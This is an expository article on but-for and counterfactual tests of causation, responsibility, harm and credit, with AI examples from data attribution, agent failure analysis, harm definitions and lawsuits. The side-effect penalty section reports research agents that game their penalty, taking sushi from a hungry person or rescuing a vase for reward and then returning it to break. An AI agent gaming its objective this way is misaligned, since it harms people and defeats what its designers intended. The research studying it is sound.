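# Counterfactual dependence as a test of responsibility for AI harms and credit

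## The but-for test and its uses in AI

An act, an agent or a piece of data passes the but-for test for an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light passes the test. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and lawyers sometimes use the Latin *sine qua non*. The but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

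David Hume stated a version of the but-for test in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory of causation on it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out Lewis's theory. One of his refinements that matters in practice is that the cause and the effect must be distinct events. A chatbot could not have given a wrong answer without answering, but answering did not cause the wrong answer, because giving a wrong answer already includes answering.

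The test also requires holding the past fixed. Suppose two chatbots learned the same false claim from the same web page. If we remove the first chatbot's answer and leave the page alone, the second chatbot is still wrong. The same holds in reverse, so neither answer caused the other. Lewis ruled out reasoning backwards that if the first chatbot had been right, the page must have been right, and so the second chatbot would have been right too.

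The but-for test is also harder to apply to language models because they usually pick their words partly at random, so removing a cause X may only make an outcome less likely. For such cases, Lewis counted the outcome as dependent on X if its chance would have been much lower without X.

### Where the test turns up in AI

At least five lines of work on AI rest on some form of the test. One is data valuation, where people who price or audit training data want to know what a document contributed to a model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal method, which is to train a model with and without the documents in question, using the same procedure, and compare the two models' errors on a chosen example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that retraining large models to make this comparison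 costs too much, so researchers rely on estimates.

A similar problem comes up in training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and the reward often arrives only at the end of a long run. Credit assignment means working out which steps led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem for language models. For teams of agents, one long-standing method is the difference reward, which *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes as replacing one agent's action with a fixed default. The agent's reward is then the amount the team's reward would have dropped with that replacement.

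When an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with tools) fails, developers need to know which step to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the but-for test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, where they call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. But many methods for finding decisive errors never run the corrected version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that in these methods a judge, often another language model, only reads the finished transcript and names the failure.

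Causation is also disputed in court. In November 2025 OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine by stating that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to suicidal thoughts Raine had described having for several years before he used the chatbot. In another suit, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive.

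Computer scientists have also used the but-for test to define responsibility and blame mathematically. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) calculate how much each of two self-driving cars contributed to a crash at a snowy junction, given how likely each was to stop if it braked. They say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

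### Structural causal models

Many of the formal definitions use a structural causal model, and a very small one is enough to compute with. In the version that Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use, a model consists of variables and equations. Some variables (the exogenous ones) get their values from outside the model. Each of the others (the endogenous ones) has an equation that fixes its value from the rest. Here is a made-up model in which 1 means yes and 0 means no:

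- D = 1 (a training document states a wrong drug dose)
- T = 1 (the user trusts the chatbot and does not check)
- C = D (the chatbot gives the wrong dose if the document is present)
- H = C and T (the user takes the wrong dose)

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. C = D means that the document determines what the chatbot does, and changing the chatbot's answer does not change the document.

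An intervention shows what would have happened under some change by replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on that variable. Setting C to 0 gives H = 0 and I = 0, so the chatbot's answer passes the but-for test. D stays at 1, as Lewis's rule about the past requires. In general, an outcome depends counterfactually on X if setting X to some other value would change the outcome.

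The document also passes, since setting D to 0 makes C and then H equal to 0. The user's trust passes too, because setting T to 0 makes H equal to 0 even when C is 1. Any number of factors can pass the but-for test for the same outcome, so passing it does not make any one of them *the* cause.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) models an agent's run using the agent's actions and the results its tools return as variables. Shah intervenes by changing one variable and letting the agent continue from there. Because the agent's choices are partly random, Shah runs the continuation many times and compares how often it ends badly.

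All of these verdicts depend on the model used. Halpern and Pearl accept that the same event can be a cause in one model and not in a very similar one. They count this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. I think they are right, but it also means that a neat calculation can hide a contested assumption. For example, if T is left out of the model above, we can't use the model to assess the user's role.

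### Three invented cases

The test is easy to apply in that model because each link is the only one of its kind. The next three cases, all invented, involve the same wrong dose but lack that feature.

In the two-document case, two training documents state the wrong dose, and the chatbot repeats it if either is present:

- X1 = 1, X2 = 1
- Y = X1 or X2

Setting X1 to 0 gives Y = (0 or 1) = 1, and setting X2 to 0 gives Y = (1 or 0) = 1. Neither document passes the but-for test, although removing both gives Y = 0. This is called overdetermination, where two or more causes operate and each alone would have been enough, so none was necessary. Halpern and Pearl's example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start has the same equation.

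Real training data contains a lot of redundancy. Yu and colleagues give the example of Marie Curie's birthplace, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that removing one example and retraining takes out only what that example alone contributed, while whatever it shared with other examples stays in the model.

In the backup-page case, the chatbot gives the wrong dose (C = 1) and the user takes it (H = 1). A web page with the same wrong dose was also available (B = 1), and had the chatbot not answered, the user would have read the page (R) and taken the dose anyway:

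- R = B and not C
- H = C or R

| Intervention | C | B | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot's answer fails the test because, without it, the user would have read the page and been misled anyway. This is called preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. The page also fails the test, because the user never read it. The test therefore gives the same result for the answer that misled the user and for a page that played no part.

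Preemption is a more serious problem for the test than cases where two causes both run to completion. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about those cases, so a theory's failure there could be excused. But in the standard example of preemption, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have, and people usually judge that Suzy's throw caused the shattering, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

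In the thousand-document case, 1,000 documents carry the error and the model repeats it if at least 600 are present:

- X1 = X2 = … = X1000 = 1
- Y = 1 if X1 + X2 + … + X1000 ≥ 600, and 0 otherwise

Removing any one document leaves 999, so Y is still 1. An investigator who retrained the model without each document in turn would find no change in any of the thousand runs. Y changes only if at least 401 documents are removed. This is diffuse contribution, in which each of very many small inputs makes no detectable difference by itself. Unlike in the two-document case, no document here could have produced the error alone.

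Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss an election with the same structure. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote passes the test, but if the result is 6–5, all six winning votes do. Likewise, if exactly 600 of the documents had carried the error, removing any one would have left 599, so all 600 would have passed. When an error spreads more widely, contributors that each passed the test can therefore all fail it.

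### Cause, responsibility, blame, liability and credit

It would be strange to conclude that nothing caused the wrong dose in these cases. How much a failed but-for test matters depends on which question someone was using it to answer, and people often confuse five different questions.

Whether something caused an outcome depends on how the outcome came about, regardless of fault. Lewis held that counterfactual dependence between distinct events is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so an event can fail the but-for test and still be a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation and the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test are attempts to identify the causes that the but-for test misses.

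Responsibility, in Chockler and Halpern's technical sense, comes in degrees. A voter in the 11–0 election has some responsibility for the result, but less than a winning voter in the 6–5 one. Other researchers, including Mu and Najib, divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the richer notion of moral responsibility to involve causation, blameworthiness and intention.

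Blame depends on what an agent believed, or should have believed, when it acted. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment is fully responsible for the death, but the doctor perhaps deserves no blame. They also describe a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Only one marksman causes the death, but all ten have the same degree of blame. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, blame also depends on what the agent would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm, since people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another. In the two-document case, one author might have copied the dose from a trusted handbook while the other made it up. Their documents have the same causal role, so the difference in blame comes entirely from what each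 author knew.

Courts decide legal liability under rules, and neither carelessness nor the but-for test settles it alone. Open Casebook's *Causation* explains that negligence requires both a breach of duty and a harm that the breach caused. Someone who speeds through a crossing is not liable for an unrelated accident there a few minutes later, however careless the driving was. When two negligent parties each did enough to cause the harm on their own, courts tend not to excuse either because of the other, even though neither passes the but-for test. Passing the test does not guarantee liability either, because the law also requires a sufficiently close connection to the harm, called proximate cause.

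The same test can be used to assign credit for good outcomes. If the two documents had stated the correct dose, neither would pass the test for the chatbot's correct answer, and a scheme that paid authors strictly by that test would pay both nothing. In reinforcement learning, credit is a number used to adjust the model and implies no merit. Zhang defines the causal version as the expected difference in reward between the step the model took and a stated alternative, starting from the same point. Changing the alternative changes the quantity, so the same tool call can earn a lot of credit compared with doing nothing and none compared with another tool that would have worked equally well.

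## Choosing the comparison and deciding what counts as harm

Anyone who runs the but-for test must first choose how to describe the outcome and what to put in place of the act they remove, and either choice can change the answer.

In the backup-page case, the chatbot's answer fails the test if the outcome is "the user took the wrong dose", because the user would have found the same wrong dose on a web page. If the outcome is "the user took the wrong dose at 9:04", the answer passes, because reading the page would have taken a few minutes longer. But a slow internet connection that delayed the user until 9:04 also passes. As the description of the outcome gets more specific, more factors pass, including many that nobody would want to blame.

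A description of the outcome can also be too coarse. Everyone dies eventually, so no medical error passes the test if the outcome is only that the patient died at some point. Descriptions usually work best when they include the details people care about, such as how bad an injury was or how many years of life someone lost, and leave out those that matter only because they make a particular suspect pass.

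### Four baselines

Whatever replaces the removed act is the baseline. Suppose an online shop sells $100,000 of goods a month and hands its advertising to an AI agent just as a recession starts. The agent makes a bidding error, and monthly sales end up at $90,000. With these invented numbers, four common baselines give four different results:

| Baseline | What it means here | Sales under the baseline | Effect of the agent |
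|---|---|---|---|
| The state before the act | Last month's sales | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
| Nothing at all | No advertising | $70,000 | +$20,000 |
| The usual practice | A human advertising agency | $85,000 | +$5,000 |
| A careful version of the same act | The same agent without the bidding error | $95,000 | −$5,000 |

All of these figures are correct. An owner deciding whether to go back to the agency needs the third row, and an owner claiming compensation for the bidding error needs the fourth.

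The state before the act is the easiest baseline to observe, and some work on AI agents still uses it. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to an agent's owner, the person who deploys it, by two conditions: the owner is worse off than in the starting state, and one of the agent's actions caused the change. This baseline ignores changes that would have happened without the act. If sales had been about to rise to $130,000 and the agent's error held them at $110,000, the owner would still be better off than at the start, so the error would not count as harm. The causation condition doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to owners who have ended up worse off.

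### Removing the fault or removing the conduct

The English case *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee* shows why courts use the careful version. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night watchmen who had been vomiting since drinking tea at about 5 am went to a hospital emergency department. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told the nurse by phone to send them home to their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later.

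The judge found that the hospital had fallen below the proper standard of care but was not liable, because even if it had admitted Mr Barnett, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time. The judge compared what happened with what a careful hospital could have done that morning, rather than with an instant diagnosis and antidote.

Mr Barnett's case was about a failure to act, so the court had no conduct to remove and had to ask what would have happened with proper care. When someone does act, removing the fault and removing the conduct can give opposite results. For example, a chatbot might recommend a normal dose of a painkiller but leave out the standard warning for people with kidney disease, and a user with kidney disease might take it and fall ill. The user would have taken nothing without the chatbot's answer, so the answer is a but-for cause of the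 illness. But if this user always ignores such warnings, the missing warning is not. A negligence claim over the missing warning would therefore be hard to win, while a developer deciding whether the chatbot should recommend painkillers at all would still want to count the illness.

### When there is more than one careful alternative

"What a careful person would have done" may describe more than one act. A careful chatbot could have refused to answer, added a warning or sent the user to a pharmacist, and these might have led to different outcomes. Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this problem causal underdetermination. The but-for test gives two contradictory results, and the facts alone are not enough to choose between them.

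Suppose a surgeon carelessly chooses a procedure that injures a patient, when two other procedures would have been acceptable. The patient would have had a 60% chance of the same injury under procedure A and a 20% chance under procedure B. Civil courts generally require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. The chance that the careless choice made the difference is 40% if the court compares it with A, so the claim fails, but 80% if the court compares it with B, so the claim succeeds.

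In *Castro v San Diego Gas & Electric*, a California appeal court held that a defendant who disproves causation on one theory of negligence need not disprove it on another. Gilboa objects that careless defendants can then escape liability by choosing afterwards whichever careful alternative would have helped the victim least.

One of Gilboa's solutions is to average over the alternatives. Here that gives a probability of causation of 1 − (0.6 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.6, so the surgeon is liable. This is fairer than letting the defendant choose the comparison, but the result depends on the weights. If 80% of careful surgeons would have used procedure A, the average risk of injury is 0.52, the probability of causation falls to 0.48 and the claim fails again.

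### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

So far, an act has passed the test if it made a difference to an event. Harm also requires the difference to be for the worse. On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

This is the but-for test applied to a person's welfare, and it fails in the same way in cases of preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. The paper also describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The account implies that the drone harmed nobody, which few people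 would accept.

The account also counts too much as harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. Most people would say that Batman failed to benefit Robin, not that he harmed him.

### Richens, Beard and Thompson: a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative account but require the user to state a default action. The harm done by an action is then the expected value of

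max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

given everything known about what happened. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Because of the max, someone's gain cannot cancel someone else's loss. In the golf example the natural default is that Batman keeps his clubs, so keeping them does no harm. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would be harmful.

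Their main example is a choice between two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients recover, but doctors favour the mild one.

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that patients have three independent traits. Half would survive untreated, 40% do not respond to the mild drug, and 20% have a fatal allergy to the risky one. With no treatment as the default, the mild drug harms nobody, since everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. The risky drug harms the patients who are allergic and would have survived untreated, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. It also saves 40% of all patients, while the mild drug saves 30%. Benefit minus harm is 30% for both drugs, so their recovery rates match.

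An agent that maximises recovery has no reason to prefer either drug. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the agent's utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%.

A simpler penalty, such as taking points off for every death that follows the risky drug, does not reliably produce the same caution. Richens and colleagues prove this for all factual objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. For any such objective, under mild conditions, the environment can change so that an agent maximising it will do needless harm, even if the agent retrains after the change. Harm is needless if another action was at least as good on average and less harmful.

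For example, suppose new formulations of the two drugs swap their effects, so that the formerly mild drug now cures 80% and kills 20%, and the formerly risky one now cures 60% and otherwise does nothing. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so all the data the objective uses are unchanged. The agent will therefore make the same choice, even though the harmless drug is now the other one. The theorem shows only that such changes exist, not how common they are, but it does rule out a reward based purely on actions and outcomes as a general guarantee against harm.

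### Beckers, Chockler and Halpern: a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare in place of a default action. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person's utility is below the default
- the act, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one

"Caused" here means actual causation in Halpern's sense, which lets us hold some facts fixed when we check for dependence. In the Batman example, the cannonball did not actually kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

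The default utility separates harm from failure to benefit. A waiter in the United States or Europe is worse off without a tip than with one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a reasonable default includes the tip, so withholding it is harmful. In much of Europe, a reasonable default doesn't include the tip, so withholding it is only a failure to benefit the waiter. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about defaults, and consider it an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit.

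Richens and colleagues can handle preemption by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled rule for choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues reply with two awkward cases for the default-utility definition that Beckers and colleagues use. In the first, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer harmed the soldier under this definition, although no rescue could have succeeded. In the second case, Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it. Bob ends up at his default, so the theft counts as harmless.

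### Both definitions on the two drugs

In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the same two drugs get quite different scores:

| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The three patient traits explain the gap. On the mild drug, 20% of patients die. Four in five of them, or 16% of all patients, have no allergy to the risky drug and would have lived on it. Richens and colleagues leave these patients out because they compare the mild drug only with no treatment, whereas Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once.

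The risky drug kills 20% of patients, and Beckers and colleagues count all of them as harmed. That includes the 4% who would have died of the disease under either of the other options. The drug killed them before the disease could, so this is another case of preemption, and a but-for comparison misses the harm.

Both definitions rank the mild drug as less harmful. The figures from Richens and colleagues are closer to how medicine normally describes a drug's dangers, since few people would say a drug harmed a patient it had no effect on. 20% seems the better answer for the patients the risky drug killed.

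### Side-effect penalties for AI agents

The choice of baseline also affects how agents behave. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward for changing the world more than their task requires. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for the distance between the current state and a baseline state. One of the paper's distance measures, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach other states.

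In one of the small grid worlds used to test the baselines, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage, and the agent learns to take the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. Using inaction as the baseline (what the world would be like had the agent done nothing from the start) removes this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

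Comparing with inaction fails in a different world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break.

On a scale where 1 is the best performance, agents with no penalty at all scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Agents with relative reachability and the wrong baseline scored 0, so a penalty meant to make them safer made them worse. (One version of the measure, which ignored reversible changes, did avoid breaking the vase.)

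Krakovna and colleagues got good results in both worlds with stepwise inaction, which compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, the next comparison starts from a safe vase, so the agent has nothing to undo. To catch delayed damage, they also simulated what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

### Objections and refinements since 2024

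A newer objection is that counterfactual harm can rank options in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
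| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multi-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

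Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which cannot produce a circle. But the choice of utilities is itself arbitrary, and they show that a suitable choice can put the three options in any order. The circle also depends on two choices already discussed, how finely we distinguish outcomes and which baseline we use. If only death matters, both antibiotics beat no treatment and the circle disappears. It also disappears if the doctor always compares with no treatment instead of changing the baseline from one comparison to the next, because each option then gets a single harm score, and scores cannot form a circle.

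Another worry about giving harm more weight than benefit is that, when the outcome is death, more people will generally die than under a policy that simply maximises survival, as *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, illustrate this with two revolvers, one with a 1/6 chance of killing you and one with a 1/7 chance. Suppose the two outcomes are independent, and you give surviving with the safer gun when the other would have killed you half the weight of the reverse. The safer gun then scores 1/2 × (1/6 × 6/7) = 3/42 and the more dangerous one scores 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42, so you pick the more dangerous gun.

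Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer by applying the same numbers to a different case. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Five sixths of people avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths do if given bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people and causes it for about 12%. A judge who thinks harm caused by the state should count double could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences meet the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. Preferences can become circular when people consider only actual outcomes and let the comparison change with the options on offer.

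That answers the charge of inconsistency, but harm is still hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. In the two-drug example, a trial would show 50% survival untreated and 80% on either drug. Given those figures, each drug could be harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues get 0% and 10% from assumptions about how the drugs work, which the trial alone could not supply.

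In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train agents with a penalty for the share of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action. They recommend recalculating that share over a range of plausible correlations between the outcomes under the agent's action and the reference action. In their toy example of four patients and two rounds of treatment, operating every time gives a total outcome of 30 and harms patients half the time, while operating only in the first round gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

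### Checking a baseline

The simplest check is to use another equally reasonable baseline. If each drug serves as the baseline for the other, both harm 16% of patients. So the mild drug is harmless only compared with no treatment, and anyone who reports the result should say so.

A baseline can also hide harm if it already contains the act being judged. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a fatal allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero when the default action is also to follow the guidelines. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default in this case. A company that compares a new chatbot with its previous one has the same problem, because the comparison will not reveal errors that both share.

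A baseline may also include a disaster, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car does not count as harm when compared with inaction. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that a similar baseline is hard to define for every task.

Finally, the comparison may leave out an option. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed the system two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob much more severely. On their definition the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle.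 If the model includes that third option, the manufacturer's defence fails if Bob is right that he could have swerved. The system allows drivers 10 seconds to react and the crash was 8 seconds away, so the dispute is about whether Bob could have taken over in time.

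## Finding causes when there is a duplicate or a backup

When two documents state the same wrong dose, the but-for test counts neither as a cause. It also doesn't count a chatbot's answer as a cause if a web page would have misled the user anyway. Two other methods can find these causes. Under the NESS test, which comes from law, X is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without X. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which comes from computer science, X can count as a cause even if the outcome depends on it only when we fix some of the other variables.

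### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), worked out the NESS test in detail, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. X is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. To apply the test:

1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Pick a set of them that includes X and was enough for the outcome.
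3. Take X out. If the rest of the set is not enough, X is a cause.

X only has to be necessary within one such set, even if the outcome would have happened without X. Wright and Puppe, in *Causation*, call this weak necessity, in contrast to the strong necessity that the but-for test requires.

In the two-document case, either document is enough to produce the error by itself, and the error doesn't occur without at least one of them, so both are causes. In the thousand-document case, it takes 600 documents to produce the error. Any document can be part of a set of 600, and removing it leaves 599, which is too few, so all 1,000 are causes.

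In the backup-page case, the chatbot's answer passes because it was enough for the user to take the wrong dose. But the page may pass too, although nobody read it. If the page is available, the user takes the wrong dose whatever the chatbot does, because the user either hears it from the chatbot or reads it on the page.

Wright answers that the set must be *causally* sufficient, which he distinguishes from analytical or empirical sufficiency in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001). Roughly, the whole process leading from the condition to the outcome must have taken place. Here it did not, because the user never read the page.

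Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright says the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning and drinking the tea already look sufficient for her death, since she dies either way. If we must list everything the poison needed to work, we should also include that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. It is unclear where the list would end.

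This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to compute an answer, but lawyers still use the test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that no critic had undermined its central idea. Wright (2021), who is not a neutral observer, reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that learn of it.

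Structural causal models can fill the gap. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses them to give a NESS-style definition of causation. He also gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet them.

### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, X is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model if it meets three conditions:

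- **AC1:** X and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** Under some permitted contingency, the outcome depends on X.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is necessary because X can be a group of events. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

The definition has three versions, which differ only in AC2. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced the latest one and compares all three:

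| Version | Permitted contingencies | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Set other variables to any values | With X as it actually was, the outcome must still happen under the contingency, even if we reset variables on the path from X to the outcome to their actual values |
| Updated (2005) | The same | The outcome must also still happen if we apply only part of the contingency |
| Modified (2015) | Hold other variables at their actual values | None |

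The modified version needs no extra check because, if X and the variables we hold fixed keep their actual values, nothing changes, so the outcome still happens.

The 2005 update deals with an example by Hopkins and Pearl in which a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires his own gun. A loads the gun, B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had fired and C had not. Under the updated definition it is not a cause, because if we change only C's action, so that he does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. The modified definition gives the same result more directly, since it does not allow us to suppose that B fired.

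All three versions count every event that passes the but-for test as a cause. They differ only in how they classify some of the events that fail it.

### The two documents

The two-document model is Y = X1 or X2, with both documents present. Under the original and updated definitions, we can set X2 to 0. Y is then 1 with the first document and 0 without it, so the first document is a cause. The second is a cause for the same reason.

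Under the modified definition, X2 has to stay at 1, and then Y is 1 whatever X1 is, so the first document is not a cause by itself, and neither is the second. Setting both variables to 0 gives Y = 0, so the pair is the cause, and each document is *part of a cause*. Halpern says the things we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to these parts.

This makes the modified definition more informative. If the chatbot repeated the error only when both documents contained it, each document would pass the but-for test and be a cause by itself. Under the original definition, each document is a cause in both situations, so that definition does not distinguish cases where either document is enough to produce the error from cases where both are required.

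In the thousand-document case, any group of 401 documents is a cause under the modified definition, because removing any 401 prevents the error and removing fewer does not. Every document belongs to some such group, so every document is part of a cause.

### The backup page and the second rock

In the backup-page model, R = B and not C (the user reads the page if it is available and the chatbot does not answer), and H = C or R. R was actually 0, so the modified definition lets us hold it there:

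| Change | C | B | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 and hold R at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0, with or without holding R at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the user does not take the wrong dose, so the chatbot's answer is a cause. No similar change shows that the page is a cause, because the chatbot's answer misleads the user whether or not the page exists. Removing both the page and the answer prevents the harm, but removing only the answer while holding R at 0 is enough, so AC3 excludes the pair, and the page is not even part of a cause.

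Suzy and Billy's rocks work the same way. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit first, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits. All three versions of the definition agree on this.

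Holding R at 0 switches off the backup, which played no part in the actual events, so that we can see what the chatbot's answer did. This contingency is not a prediction of what would have happened without the chatbot, since this user would then have read the page.

The investigator still needs evidence that R was 0. Halpern compares this to a court case in which two people shot at a victim, and the side where the bullet entered can show whose shot was fatal. In the chatbot case, similar evidence might be a browser history showing that the user never opened the page.

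### What the calculation costs

These examples are easy to work by hand because they have few variables. In general, checking a suspected cause means searching through sets of variables to hold fixed, and each extra variable doubles the number of sets.

Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. This means a yes answer is quick to confirm given the right contingency, but no known method finds that contingency quickly in every case. For a group of events, we must also show that no smaller group works, which Halpern proves makes the problem D₁ᵖ-complete, a somewhat harder class. The problem is harder still under the original definition (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) and the updated one (D₂ᵖ-complete), because their extra check must hold for every choice of variables to reset.

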